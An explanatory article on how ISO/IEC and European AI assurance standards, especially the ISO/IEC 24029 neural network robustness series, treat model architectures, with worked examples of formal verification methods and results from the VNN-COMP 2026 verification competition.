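# How AI assurance standards differentiate between model architectures and application types

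## What assurance standards are and how they describe AI systems

AI assurance is the work of producing evidence that an AI system does what people expect of it and will continue to do so. An assurance standard is a published document that specifies or recommends which tests to run, which records to keep and which risks to examine before release. Companies use standards to organise their own work, customers write them into contracts, and lawmakers refer to them instead of putting technical detail in statutes. The systems range from hand-written rules for approving loans to neural networks that write text, so anyone using a standard needs to check which systems it covers and whether it applies the same requirements to all of them.

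Two committees write a large share of the AI documents. SC 42 is a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). JTC 21 is its European counterpart, which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, counts 44 published documents and 48 in development at SC 42 in July 2026, and 18 published and 35 in development at JTC 21.

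### Kinds of document and their force

ISO and IEC publish several kinds of document under similar-looking numbers, and the kind of document limits what it can require. The ninth edition of the *Directives, Part 2* (ISO/IEC, 2021), which contains the drafting rules for their committees, explains the differences. Slides by Japan's standards bodies (JISC/JSA, 2026) still cite that edition.

An International Standard has gone through the full process of consensus and approval. Committees publish a Technical Specification (TS) when support for an International Standard falls short, consensus is in doubt or the technology is still changing. A TS may still contain requirements. A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) meets an urgent market need and rests on narrower agreement, either among the experts of one working group or within an outside organisation. A Technical Report (TR) collects information,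 such as a survey of the state of the art. Under a note that ISO and IEC added in 2021, it cannot contain requirements, recommendations or permissions. For example, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), numbered TR 24029-1, gives background on ways to assess the robustness of neural networks, and no organisation can claim to conform to it.

Labels also show a document's stage of development. DIS marks a draft International Standard that national bodies can still comment and vote on, FDIS marks a final draft, and prEN marks a draft European standard.

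Inside a document, the verb carries the force. The Directives fix the meaning of five verbs, which the table pairs with invented examples.

| Verb | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| shall | A requirement, with no deviation open to anyone who claims conformity | The developer shall report the error rate on data kept out of training. |
| should | A recommendation, which leaves other courses open | The developer should repeat the test with data from a second hospital. |
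| may | A permission | The developer may use simulated data for rare cases. |
| can | A possibility or capability | Spelling mistakes can lower accuracy. |
| must | A constraint from outside the document, such as a law | The developer must comply with national privacy law. |

According to the ISO/IEC Directives, a document imposes no obligation by itself, though a law or contract that refers to it can impose one. This applies even to provisions worded with "shall".

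European law makes such a link through harmonised standards, which CEN, CENELEC or the telecommunications body ETSI write at the request of the European Commission. According to the Commission's answers to common questions about the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, a system that complies with a harmonised standard is presumed to conform to the law once the Official Journal of the EU cites that standard. An authority that doubts the system then has to disprove its conformity. The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and none of the ten refers to a model architecture. The Commission reviews a standard after publication and before citation, so publication alone does not allow EN 18286:2026, a standard on quality management for the AI Act, to give this presumption.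 Documents that contain only guidance and recommendations cannot give it at all, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service.

Regulators such as the United States Food and Drug Administration write guidance to explain what evidence they expect under the laws they enforce. This guidance usually creates no legal duty, but a company that departs from it has to persuade the same regulator in another way that it meets the law's requirements.

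Under the Directives' performance principle, committees have to express requirements in terms of performance rather than design whenever they can. For a table, "four wooden legs" is ISO/IEC's example of a design requirement, while a test of stability and strength is a performance requirement. Applied to AI, the principle favours a limit on the error rate over an instruction to use a certain kind of network. There are exceptions, as with pressure vessels, where a committee may need to refer to the manufacturing process or even require its inspection. The Directives also acknowledge that performance tests can be long and costly. Another rule allows only requirements that someone can verify, so a committee that wants "adequate" robustness has to find a test for it. If a standard never mentions architecture, its committee may simply have followed these rules.

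### Standards for all sectors and standards for some

A horizontal standard applies across sectors, while a sector standard applies to only one, such as medical devices or railways. The Joint Research Centre wanted the AI Act's standards to be as horizontal as possible, with additional requirements where necessary for particular sectors or types of system, such as computer vision and language processing.

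Some standards are limited to a sector, and others to a type of system. A medical-device standard can cover both a rule-based dose calculator and a neural network that reads X-rays, because both are used in patient care. ISO/IEC 23282, which Portail Qualité listed in July 2026 as still in development, concerns the evaluation of language-processing systems, whether a hospital or a bank runs them. The same list contains a European draft for computer vision, prEN 18281. Neither title mentions an architecture, and engineers can build both kinds of system with several different architectures.

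### Five properties of one system

Five properties of a system recur in these documents, and people often merge them in everyday talk about AI. Architecture is the structure of the model, for example a convolutional network or a decision tree. The learning paradigm is how developers fit the model to data, whether with labelled examples (supervised), without labels (unsupervised), with targets drawn from the raw data (self-supervised) or with rewards (reinforcement). The task is the kind of output the system produces, such as a class, a number, a ranking or text. The domain is the set of inputs, within stated bounds, that the system is meant to handle. Use is the purpose for which people rely on the output and the setting in which they do so.

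One example is a system on a hospital's server that sorts medical notes into "urgent" and "routine". Its model is a transformer, a neural network that weighs each part of a text against the other parts. Developers first trained it by self-supervision, hiding words in a large body of text and having the model predict them. They then fine-tuned it, continuing its training on a smaller set of notes that clinicians had labelled. The table shows that developers can change each property without changing the other four.

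| Property | In the hospital's system | A change to this property alone |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer | A recurrent network, trained in the same two steps |
| Learning paradigm | Self-supervised, then supervised | The same transformer, trained from the start on labelled notes only |
| Task | Classification | An urgency score from 0 to 100 in place of two classes |
| Domain | English notes of up to 2,000 words from one hospital | Notes from a second hospital with other abbreviations |
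| Use | Helping clinicians on the hospital's server decide which note to read first | A later audit of the same notes on a university's computers |

In practice, the properties occur together more often than they appear to in the table. Developers rarely pre-train a decision tree by self-supervision, and a change of domain often requires new training. The separation still matters when reading a standard, because a reader can't tell from the word "transformer" whether anyone's health depends on the output, or from the word "medical" whether the system contains a neural network.

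### The two vocabularies

The common terms come from two International Standards. *Information technology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) covers AI in general, and *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)* (ISO/IEC 23053, 2022) describes systems that learn from data. Committees reuse the definitions from both in other standards, such as the draft ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 on neural network robustness.

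The starting point in 22989 is wide. An AI system is an engineered system that produces outputs such as content, forecasts or decisions for objectives that people have defined. Learning is no part of that definition. A model, likewise, is any physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of a system, a process or data. A set of diagnostic rules that a physician dictated to a programmer can therefore be an AI system, and ISO/IEC have a name for it: an expert system, which holds knowledge from human experts and infers solutions from it. (EU law has a legal definition of its own.)

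ISO/IEC 22989 divides AI in two ways. The first separates symbolic AI, which manipulates symbols according to explicit rules, from subsymbolic AI, which encodes information implicitly from experience or raw data. The second places machine learning under one heading and expert systems and logic programming under another, "Engineering". These divisions can classify the same system differently. The standard lists decision trees as an example of machine learning because an algorithm fits them to data, yet a finished tree is a set of explicit if-then rules that a person can read. It therefore belongs with neural networks if models are grouped by how they are made, but may belong with expert systems if they are grouped by how they reach an answer.

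Neural networks are one family of machine learning methods. They consist of simple computing units joined by weighted connections, and training adjusts the weights. ISO/IEC 22989 lists them alongside Bayesian networks, decision trees and support vector machines. ISO/IEC 23053 divides them further into feed-forward, recurrent, convolutional, capsule and generative adversarial networks and a few others, according to the contents list of Standards Australia's identical adoption, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)* (2023). Deep learning, which ISO/IEC also classify as a machine learning method, uses neural networks with many layers between input and output. A rule-based system is therefore AI but not machine learning, a decision tree is machine learning but not a neural network, and a network with a single hidden layer is a neural network but not a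 deep one.

The contents of 23053 also separate these properties. One subclause covers tasks (regression, classification, clustering, anomaly detection and dimensionality reduction) and another covers algorithms. A separate clause on learning approaches covers supervised, unsupervised, semi-supervised, self-supervised and reinforcement learning, as well as transfer learning, which reuses what a model learned on one problem for another. The categories overlap somewhat. The standard lists the generative adversarial network as a network type, but the name refers as much to a training method, in which one network produces samples and a second learns to distinguish them from real data.

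No heading in 23053 names the transformer, although researchers introduced it in 2017. The vocabulary still covers the hospital's model, because a transformer is a neural network and any clause about neural networks in general applies to it. If a committee wrote a clause only for the listed types, readers would have to work out whether it covered transformers. SC 42 has since taken up amendments on generative AI to both documents.

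### Robustness and performance

Robustness is a system's ability to maintain its performance when inputs or conditions change. TR 24029-1 uses the term in this sense. arc42, a documentation project for software architects, quotes a stricter definition from the final draft of ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems. It defines robustness as the degree to which a system maintains its functional correctness "under any circumstances". Nobody can test every circumstance, so this definition is usable only once someone states which changes count.

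arc42 points out that software engineers usually use "performance" to mean speed and efficiency, whereas AI developers use it to mean how well a system does its task. Robustness in AI standards concerns the second meaning. If the hospital's classifier were right on 95% of cleanly typed notes but 70% of notes with spelling mistakes, it would be accurate under good conditions but not robust to misspelling.

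Stability is narrower still. The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 defines it as the ability to produce an unchanged output under specified perturbations (changes to the input). A classifier that labels every note "routine" is perfectly stable but useless, so evidence of stability must be accompanied by evidence of correctness.

### Four ways to treat two systems differently

Standards can distinguish between AI systems in four ways. This grouping is meant to help the reader and does not come from any of the documents.

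- A distinction by scope lets one system in and keeps another out. ISO/IEC TS 12791, a specification of 2024 in Portail Qualité's list, deals with unwanted bias in machine learning for classification and regression. By its title, a system that writes summaries falls outside.
- A distinction by requirement covers both systems and demands different things of them. The Directives give a pattern from household appliances, where general requirements apply to every appliance and separate parts add particular ones for electric irons and for dishwashers. An AI standard on the same pattern could require a fresh test after each update only from systems that go on learning in use.
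- A distinction by method asks the same question of both systems and accepts different evidence. In ISO/IEC 24029-2, on mathematical proof techniques for neural networks, ISO/IEC (2023) included a subclause on the types of network concerned. The heading implies that the techniques do not suit every type equally, and a developer whose network they do not suit would have to show robustness by other means.
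- A distinction by example merely names both. Capsule networks and decision trees each have a heading in 23053, and nothing follows from that for the developer of either.

How much a distinction matters also depends on the kind of document it appears in. A technical report is not allowed to contain requirements, so it cannot set different ones for different systems. If its scope excludes a system, the developer loses some background reading but has the same duties as before. When a law refers to an International Standard, the standard's scope clause can determine whether the developer has to produce evidence at all.

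The hospital's classifier can fall within the scope of several standards. The 24029 series covers it because it is a transformer, which is a type of neural network. TS 12791 covers it because it performs classification, and a medical-device standard might cover it because clinicians rely on it for patients. If the developers replaced the transformer with a decision tree, the 24029 series would no longer cover the classifier, but its coverage by the other two would not change.

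## What the neural network robustness standards say about architecture

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers only neural networks, a distinction by architecture that appears in its title. Its three parts may also treat some neural networks differently from others. They are a 2021 survey of methods, a 2023 International Standard on formal methods and a December 2025 draft on statistical methods. The European drafts on accuracy and robustness, by contrast, cover AI systems in general.

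### Part 1: a survey of methods

Neural networks are hard to explain and sometimes behave unexpectedly because they are non-linear, and methods for validating other software do not always work on them. For these reasons, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 1* (2021) surveys ways to assess their robustness. It defines a neural network as having units that each apply a non-linear function to their inputs, but it sets no minimum size, so the definition covers a network of a dozen units as well as one with billions of weights.

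ISO/IEC sort the methods into three groups.

- Statistical methods measure performance on specified datasets, and other people can reproduce the results. An evaluator could use one to count how many defective units a production line turns out, and then see how the count changes under new conditions.
- Formal methods prove a mathematical property over a whole domain, for instance that a system always stays within its safety bounds. When conditions change, the evaluator asks whether they still lie in the domain where the proof holds.
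- Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement, as in a field trial. They involve subjective assessment, so a second team may not get the same result.

Each method gives only a partial indication of robustness, according to ISO/IEC, and evaluators usually combine several. The survey groups its performance measures by task, with one set for classification and another for interpolation (where the output is a number). Its contents list, which is the same in the European adoption of December 2023, has no heading for any architecture. The survey does include a separate warning about adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause an error) in deep networks, because the known remedies are only partly effective. The general workflow (state a goal, plan, test, analyse, interpret, decide) is meant for a "neural network (or other technique)" and would suit a decision tree equally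 well.

### Part 2: domains and properties

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 2* (2023) describes the use of formal methods in three steps. The evaluator represents the network as a mathematical function that captures all its possible behaviour, states the requirement in mathematical terms, and uses a tool such as a solver to check whether the function meets it. The result is a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. For example, an evaluator might check whether changing any single pixel in an image that a network labels "car" could change the label. For a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, there are about 168 billion possible altered images. A proof covers all of them, so the evaluator does not have to test each one.

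Such a question needs a domain, and ISO/IEC require clearly defined attributes to determine that domain. For a face detector, these could be a face size of at least 40 by 40 pixels and more than 70% of the face in view. Attributes are generally numbers in vision, speech and robotics, but they can be words in language processing and the edges between points in graphs.

Robustness properties can be local or global. A local property concerns one sample input and the inputs close to it. For example, if the network correctly labels an image as a car, it should give the same label to every version rotated by up to 5 degrees. A proof of this property covers only that image. A global property holds for all possible inputs, but someone has to specify which inputs are valid. ISO/IEC consider this workable for aircraft collision avoidance, where each input has its own meaning. It is harder for photographs,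 because a single pixel means little, and evaluators verify local properties more often. The difficulty comes from the data, so it affects any architecture that processes the same photographs.

ISO/IEC describe four properties and allow others. In the formulas below, f is the network, x is an input and x′ is a permitted variation of x.

- **Stability** concerns whether the output stays the same. Local stability means that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′. The hospital's classifier would be stable around one note if it kept the label "urgent" under every permitted misspelling. ISO/IEC recommend stability criteria for decisions such as classification.
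- **Sensitivity** is the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change. A criterion usually sets a threshold t, so that |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ t. A network that forecasts electricity demand might have to keep its forecast within 20 megawatts when a temperature reading shifts by up to 1 °C. This suits interpolation and regression.
- **Relevance** is the order of the inputs by their impact on the output. The evaluator compares this order with an expected one, for example by checking that the wheels count most when a network recognises a vehicle. ISO/IEC recommend it for tasks that a human could do. Experts can disagree about the right order, so the comparison protocol should include a way to settle conflicts, such as a vote.
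- **Reachability** concerns a system that acts repeatedly in an environment, and whether it can get into a given set of states. For collision avoidance, the evaluator asks whether the network's successive instructions could ever lead from the starting positions to a collision. This requires a model of the environment. If the environment is partly random, the result is a probability.

The wording is not always reliable. According to a note under the definition of sensitivity, a more sensitive network is less likely to change its output when a change in the input is informative, which contradicts the definition. The note had the opposite meaning in ISO/IEC's 2022 draft, so this looks like an editing error.

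Developers may use stability, sensitivity and relevance criteria to compare networks, but ISO/IEC require the networks to have the same task, domain and objective. They don't require the same architecture, and for sensitivity and relevance they expressly mention comparing different ones. Developers could therefore apply the same criterion to a convolutional network and a transformer that classify the same images.

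### Architectures in Part 2

In the clause on where formal methods apply, ISO/IEC write that verification techniques depend on a network's architecture, and they describe techniques for four types of network.

| Type | Definition | Techniques described |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise linear | Uses activation functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged | Conversion into an equivalent set of linear classifiers; solvers; mixed integer linear programming |
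| Binarized | Has mainly binary parameters | Exact translation into a Boolean formula, followed by Boolean satisfiability or integer linear programming |
| Recurrent | Keeps an internal state that encodes what it has processed so far | Model checking on a simpler automaton trained to approximate the network; abstract interpretation |
| Transformer | Uses self-attention to weight the effect of different parts of the input | Division of each layer into sub-layers that hold linear, simple non-linear or self-attention operations |

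The list classifies networks differently from ISO/IEC 23053, whose types include feed-forward and convolutional networks. Piecewise linearity depends on the functions inside a network, and ISO/IEC count convolutional and fully connected layers among the possible components of a piecewise linear network. A convolutional network with ReLU activations is therefore piecewise linear. If its developers replace ReLU with the smooth sigmoid function, it no longer fits that category or any of the other three, although most engineers would still call it convolutional. In 2023, ISO/IEC described piecewise linear networks as the majority of those in use.

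The four techniques also differ in what they can establish. The Boolean formula represents a binarized network exactly, so a result about the formula also holds for the network. The exact match depends on binary activations, which ISO/IEC include in their description of this network type but leave out of the formal definition. For a recurrent network, the evaluator may check an automaton that only approximates the network, so a result about the automaton may not hold for the network. For transformers, ISO/IEC identify self-attention as the hardest part to verify, because it combines values from different positions in non-linear ways. They take the transformer method in the table from a single cited paper.

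Graph neural networks, which process points and the connections between them, appear in the standard's list of abbreviations but not among its four types. The committee added that abbreviation and the definitions of the network types between ISO/IEC's 2022 draft and publication. The standard says that the four types are not exhaustive and that new architectures may bring new techniques.

In the introduction, ISO/IEC describe formal methods as applicable to all types of neural network but acknowledge that they can have problems of scale. Both statements can be true because an evaluator can apply a formal method to a very large transformer, for example, and obtain neither a proof nor a counterexample. A developer therefore can't conclude from "applicable" that a proof is feasible.

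The passages on piecewise linear, binarized and recurrent networks describe what researchers have done and contain no "shall" or "should". The clause on properties contains requirements that are the same for every architecture, such as defining the domain and the expected property for a stability criterion. Another subclause, next to the one on architectures, covers types of input data.

### Part 3: statistical measures

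ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3* (draft of 8 December 2025) names tasks (detection, classification and interpolation) and data types (text, speech, images, time series and tables). It doesn't mention convolutional, recurrent or transformer networks, and none of its requirements depends on architecture. Every organisation that uses it must document the intended domain, whether the assessment concerns conditions inside or outside that domain, and, where the method needs it, the expected response to a perturbation. It also has provisions on thresholds, hardware changes and networks that keep learning in use. Performance metrics must suit the task, and the draft refers to different documents for classification and for language processing.

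The four properties appear again with some changes. Relevance analysis works on one input at a time, and ISO/IEC warn that its results are hard to generalise when inputs have many dimensions. They recommend statistical tests of reachability only where the output has few dimensions, because a sample of sequences can easily miss the one that leads to failure.

ISO/IEC group the statistical measures into five families but do not classify them by the access an evaluator needs, so the last column of the table is inferred from how each method works.

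| Family | What the evaluator does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Compares performance in expected and unexpected conditions | Inputs, outputs and usually the correct answers |
| Targeted response | Applies a known perturbation and counts failures | Inputs and outputs |
| Separability | Estimates the smallest perturbation that could change a decision | Numerical scores, and usually gradients from inside the model |
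| Statistical reliability engineering | Estimates the probability of violating a property, or the model's uncertainty | Inputs and outputs, with predicted probabilities for entropy and internal access for Monte Carlo dropout |
| Curvature | Measures how simple or curved the set of outputs is | Outputs and training data |

The first family is the simplest. The hospital classifier's score drops 25 percentage points, from 95% on clean notes to 70% on misspelt ones, and the evaluator can measure this without access to the model's internals. Adversarial testing can require that access, because two of the techniques that ISO/IEC list for producing adversarial inputs, the Fast Gradient Sign Method and Projected Gradient Descent, use the model's gradients, which measure how the output, or a measure of its error, changes with each small change in the input.

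Targeted tests don't always need correct answers, because the evaluator can compare the network's outputs with each other. With CheckList, a method for testing language systems, an evaluator swaps neighbouring letters or adds a random web address to a text and checks whether the output changes. Some tests require the network's confidence score as well as its label. For example, to test a system that judges whether a text is positive, an evaluator can add a positive phrase and check that confidence in "positive" does not fall by more than a set amount.

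ISO/IEC describe a method for separability that uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast an output can change as the input changes. Suppose the winning class leads the next by 0.4, and this lead can shrink by at most 2 for each unit of perturbation. Then no perturbation smaller than 0.2 can change the decision. However, the evaluator estimates the constant from samples, so 0.2 is also an estimate, and proving it would require a formal method.

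Reliability engineering is about rare failures. If one perturbed input in a million causes an error, 10,000 random trials have about a 99% chance of missing it. The methods in this family therefore sample more from regions where failure is more likely. ISO/IEC also include Shannon entropy here, which measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are. A prediction of 99% against 1% has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for 50% against 50%. In the draft, low entropy across all predictions suggests robustness, but this is weak evidence on its own because a network that is confidently wrong also has low entropy.

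Monte Carlo dropout depends on the network's structure. Dropout layers switch off randomly chosen units, and developers normally use them only in training. The evaluator keeps them active, runs the same input many times and measures how much the predictions vary. An evaluator who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot do this, and one testing a network built without dropout layers would have to modify it first.

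ISO/IEC recommend separability and curvature measures only for comparing models, and advise against using them alone as an absolute assessment. The draft also describes bootstrap resampling and cross-validation, which involve training the network several times on different selections of data. Both require access to the training process as well as the finished model. For a hospital that uses its classifier through a supplier's online interface, access restricts the choice of method more than architecture does. The hospital could measure performance drops and run targeted tests itself, but would need the supplier's help with cross-validation or Monte Carlo dropout.

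Part 3 was still unpublished in June 2026, so there was no final text to compare with the draft of December 2025. ISO/IEC's catalogue page listed it that month as a draft at the close of voting, which the Serbian catalogue dates to 28 April. Its treatment of architecture could still change. After voting on the draft of Part 2 ended in October 2022, ISO/IEC took about ten months to publish it and added the definitions of network types during that period.

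### The European drafts on accuracy and robustness

CEN and CENELEC are preparing the AI trustworthiness framework series (prEN 18229), partly in response to the European Commission's requests for standards on accuracy and robustness. According to StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, the series is meant to let companies with certain high-risk AI systems obtain the presumption of conformity.

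The committee first planned to cover both subjects in one document, prEN 18229-2. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a May 2025 entry in the German standards body's project list, describes high-level horizontal requirements and a method for adapting them to particular stakeholders, domains or applications. It does not mention adapting them to particular architectures. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), the Serbian standards body's entry, has the same scope and records a procedural step as late as 5 May 2026.

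The committee has since split the work. Part 1 is now about logging and was submitted for enquiry (public comment and voting) on 28 May 2026, according to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page. DIN still lists Part 2 under the title "Accuracy and robustness", although the abstract now describes a document on transparency. Accuracy has moved to Part 4 and robustness to Part 5. DIN began both projects on 4 August 2026, and neither entry lists a draft text.

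According to its abstract, Part 4 of CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for the accuracy of AI systems in any sector. It is for organisations that place such systems on the market or put them into service. Its scope could include a decision tree that scores loan applicants, which ISO/IEC 24029 leaves out. It is unclear from the abstract whether the requirements will vary with the model, and DIN's entry for Part 5 has no abstract.

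*Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness under the AI Act, argues that horizontal standards alone are unlikely to be enough. It calls for clarity about what must be robust and to what, and says that the use case, data and model together determine which perturbations matter and which methods are suitable. Parts 2 and 3 of ISO/IEC 24029 support the point about methods: self-attention makes a proof harder, and Monte Carlo dropout requires suitable layers. A general European standard could still refer developers to more specific documents for these choices. If it required only adequate robustness, two developers could both claim to meet it with evidence that nobody could compare.

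### Which distinctions each document makes

All three parts of ISO/IEC 24029 distinguish by scope, since they cover only neural networks. In May 2024, ISO/IEC registered a proposal for a fifth part on other AI algorithms, which could widen that scope. Part 1 also distinguishes among neural networks by example, in a warning that singles out deep networks.

Part 2 distinguishes between architectures by the methods available to verify them. A developer can translate a binarized network exactly into a Boolean formula, but has to find a technique that handles self-attention to verify a transformer. The duties to define the domain and the property are the same in both cases. A team that replaces a piecewise linear network with a transformer therefore keeps those duties but may lose its best way to prove that the network meets its robustness criteria.

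Part 3 distinguishes between methods only where a technique needs a particular component, as Monte Carlo dropout does, and developers do not have to choose that technique. The scope given in the abstract of prEN 18229-4 does not distinguish between architectures. In August 2026, the public record for prEN 18229-5 contained only a title and project details, too little to classify it.

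## Why architecture changes what can be proved or measured

ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes different proof techniques for different types of neural network because those types use different arithmetic. To prove robustness over a whole domain, a tool must calculate limits on the output without running the network on each input. Calculating tight limits takes little computation for some operations but not for others. A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to show the basic methods.

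### Interval bound propagation

The invented network has two units, A = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and calculates

y = A − B − 0.1

At the point (0.6, 0.3), A is 0.3, B is 0 because its input is negative, and y is 0.2. The evaluator wants to prove that y stays above 0 when each input changes by up to a given amount, called the radius.

Interval bound propagation replaces each input with a range and carries the ranges through the network one operation at a time. For a subtraction, the lowest possible result is the lowest value of the first term minus the highest value of the second.

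| Quantity | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.51 to 0.69 |
| x₂ | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.21 to 0.39 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.12 to 0.48 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 1 | −0.20 to 0 | −0.28 to 0.08 |
| A | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.12 to 0.48 |
| B | 0 | 0 to 0.08 |
| y | 0.10 to 0.30 | −0.06 to 0.38 |

At radius 0.05, the interval calculation proves that y can't fall below 0.10. At radius 0.09, the lower bound is −0.06, which is inconclusive because there may be no input that produces this value. For y to reach −0.06, x₁ would have to be 0.51 in unit A and 0.69 in unit B at the same time. The calculation treats the two units' inputs as independent, although they are the same, and the resulting error usually grows with each further layer. But it is fast, taking about as much computation as running the network twice.

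### Exact solving by cases

A ReLU is one linear function for negative inputs and another for positive inputs. Once a tool fixes which case applies to every ReLU, the whole network is linear, and finding its minimum is routine.

At radius 0.09, unit A's input is always at least 0.12, so only one case applies. Unit B's input can be negative or positive, which leaves two cases to solve.

- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, B is 0 and y = x₁ − x₂ − 0.1. The minimum is 0.02, at x₁ = 0.51 and x₂ = 0.39.
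- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, y = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.1, which simplifies to 0.9 − 2x₂. The minimum is 0.12, at x₂ = 0.39.

The true minimum is therefore 0.02 and the property holds. Case splitting also finds real failures, such as the point (0.49, 0.41) at radius 0.11, where y is −0.02. Running the network on that point confirms the counterexample. In this network the property holds for every radius below 0.1, but intervals can prove it only below 0.075.

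Every undecided ReLU doubles the number of cases, so 30 of them produce about a billion. Modern tools avoid most of the splits by starting from better bounds. One technique replaces an undecided ReLU with a straight line that never lies below it. For unit B at radius 0.09, the line runs from 0 at −0.28 to 0.08 at 0.08, which gives

y ≥ x₁ − x₂ − (2/9)(x₁ + x₂ − 0.72) − 0.1

The minimum of the right-hand side is −0.02. This is better than −0.06 because x₁ and x₂ now keep the same value throughout the formula. It is still inconclusive, so the tool has to split unit B. Researchers call the combination of quick bounds and selective splitting "branch and bound".

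### Recurrence, attention, graphs and size

Convolutions and skip connections are linear, so a convolutional ReLU network poses the same kind of problem as the two-unit example, with many more units. Other architectures use operations that don't break into a few linear pieces, or take inputs that don't change smoothly.

A recurrent network applies the same layer at each step of a sequence and feeds the result into the next step. A tool can unroll it into an ordinary layered network, but 50 units over 100 steps become 5,000 units, and a proof for 100 steps doesn't cover 101. Errors in the bounds also compound. If every step makes the ranges 10% wider than necessary, they are about 117 times too wide after 50 steps. Some recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, also multiply changing quantities together, and the product has no linear pieces.

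Attention in a transformer assigns a score s to each position in the input. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The output of attention is a weighted average of the values at all positions. Both the weights and the values depend on the input, so a tool has to bound exponentials, a division and products. Suppose there are two positions, both with the value 1, and each score can lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. The output is always exactly 1, because the weights add up to 1. A tool that bounds each weight separately places each between 0.27 and 0.73, and therefore the output between 0.54 and 1.46. Dividing the range of a curved function into shorter stretches and bounding each one reduces the error but doesn't remove it, so a proof succeeds only if the property holds with some margin.

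The input to a graph network might be the atoms of a molecule and the bonds that connect them. If the connections stay fixed, a tool can often treat the network as an ordinary layered one. If they can change, the number of cases to check grows quickly, because each connection can be present or absent. A graph of 20 points has 190 possible connections, and there are more than 1.1 million ways to add or remove up to three of them. Each layer also passes information between neighbours, so changing one connection can affect points several steps away.

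Every bound takes more time and memory to compute on a larger network. But results from a yearly competition show that, for exact solving, the number of parameters matters less than the number of units that the perturbation leaves undecided.

### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP is a competition for tools that try to prove or refute properties of neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports results for 13 tools. The regular track had 24 benchmarks, with 467 networks and 3,373 instances. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A year earlier the regular track had 16 benchmarks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

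The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 instances (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple tool, which searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without splitting, solved 1,551 (46%). The table gives the winner's results on seven benchmarks. The benchmarks' proposers set the time limits, and the two limits marked as averages are a benchmark's total time divided by its number of instances.

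| Benchmark | Architecture | Parameters | Time limit per instance | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | Fully connected | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | Fully connected | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | Convolutional with skip connections | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
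| Large photographs (VGGNet16) | Convolutional | 138 million | 20 minutes (average) | 18 of 18 |
| Traffic signs | Binarized convolutional | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 seconds | 36 of 45 |
| Image generation (cGAN) | Convolutional and transformer | 0.5 to 68 million | 17 minutes (average) | 20 of 21 |
| Small photographs (ViT) | Vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to verification difficulty here. α,β-CROWN solved 15 of the VGGNet16 instances in under 30 seconds each and needed more than 17 minutes for each of the other three. Some of these properties allow only one pixel to change, so most units are already known to be active or inactive. The image generators can also be large, but they have only five inputs, so a tool can divide the input domain into smaller boxes.

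The vision transformers have less than a thousandth of VGGNet16's parameters, yet the winner failed to solve 77 of their 200 instances. Their designers had already simplified them by using only two or three layers and by replacing layer normalization, which divides by a quantity calculated from the current input, with batch normalization, which is a fixed linear operation once training ends.

The CIFAR-100 benchmark allows a closer comparison, because the same team designed it, removed the easiest proofs and set the same time limit. Excluding the 33 instances with counterexamples, α,β-CROWN proved 127 of the remaining 167 (76%), compared with 62% for the transformers, which are far smaller. The datasets and training also differ, so attention may not explain the whole gap.

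Another tool, ACT, returned proofs for all 200 transformer instances, often in about a second. This result is doubtful. The benchmark's designers had filtered out instances for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining instances may not expose a tool that returns false proofs. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

No tool proved any of the 45 traffic-sign properties, although ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes an exact translation for binarized networks. But at least 36 of the properties were false, so at most nine could have been proved.

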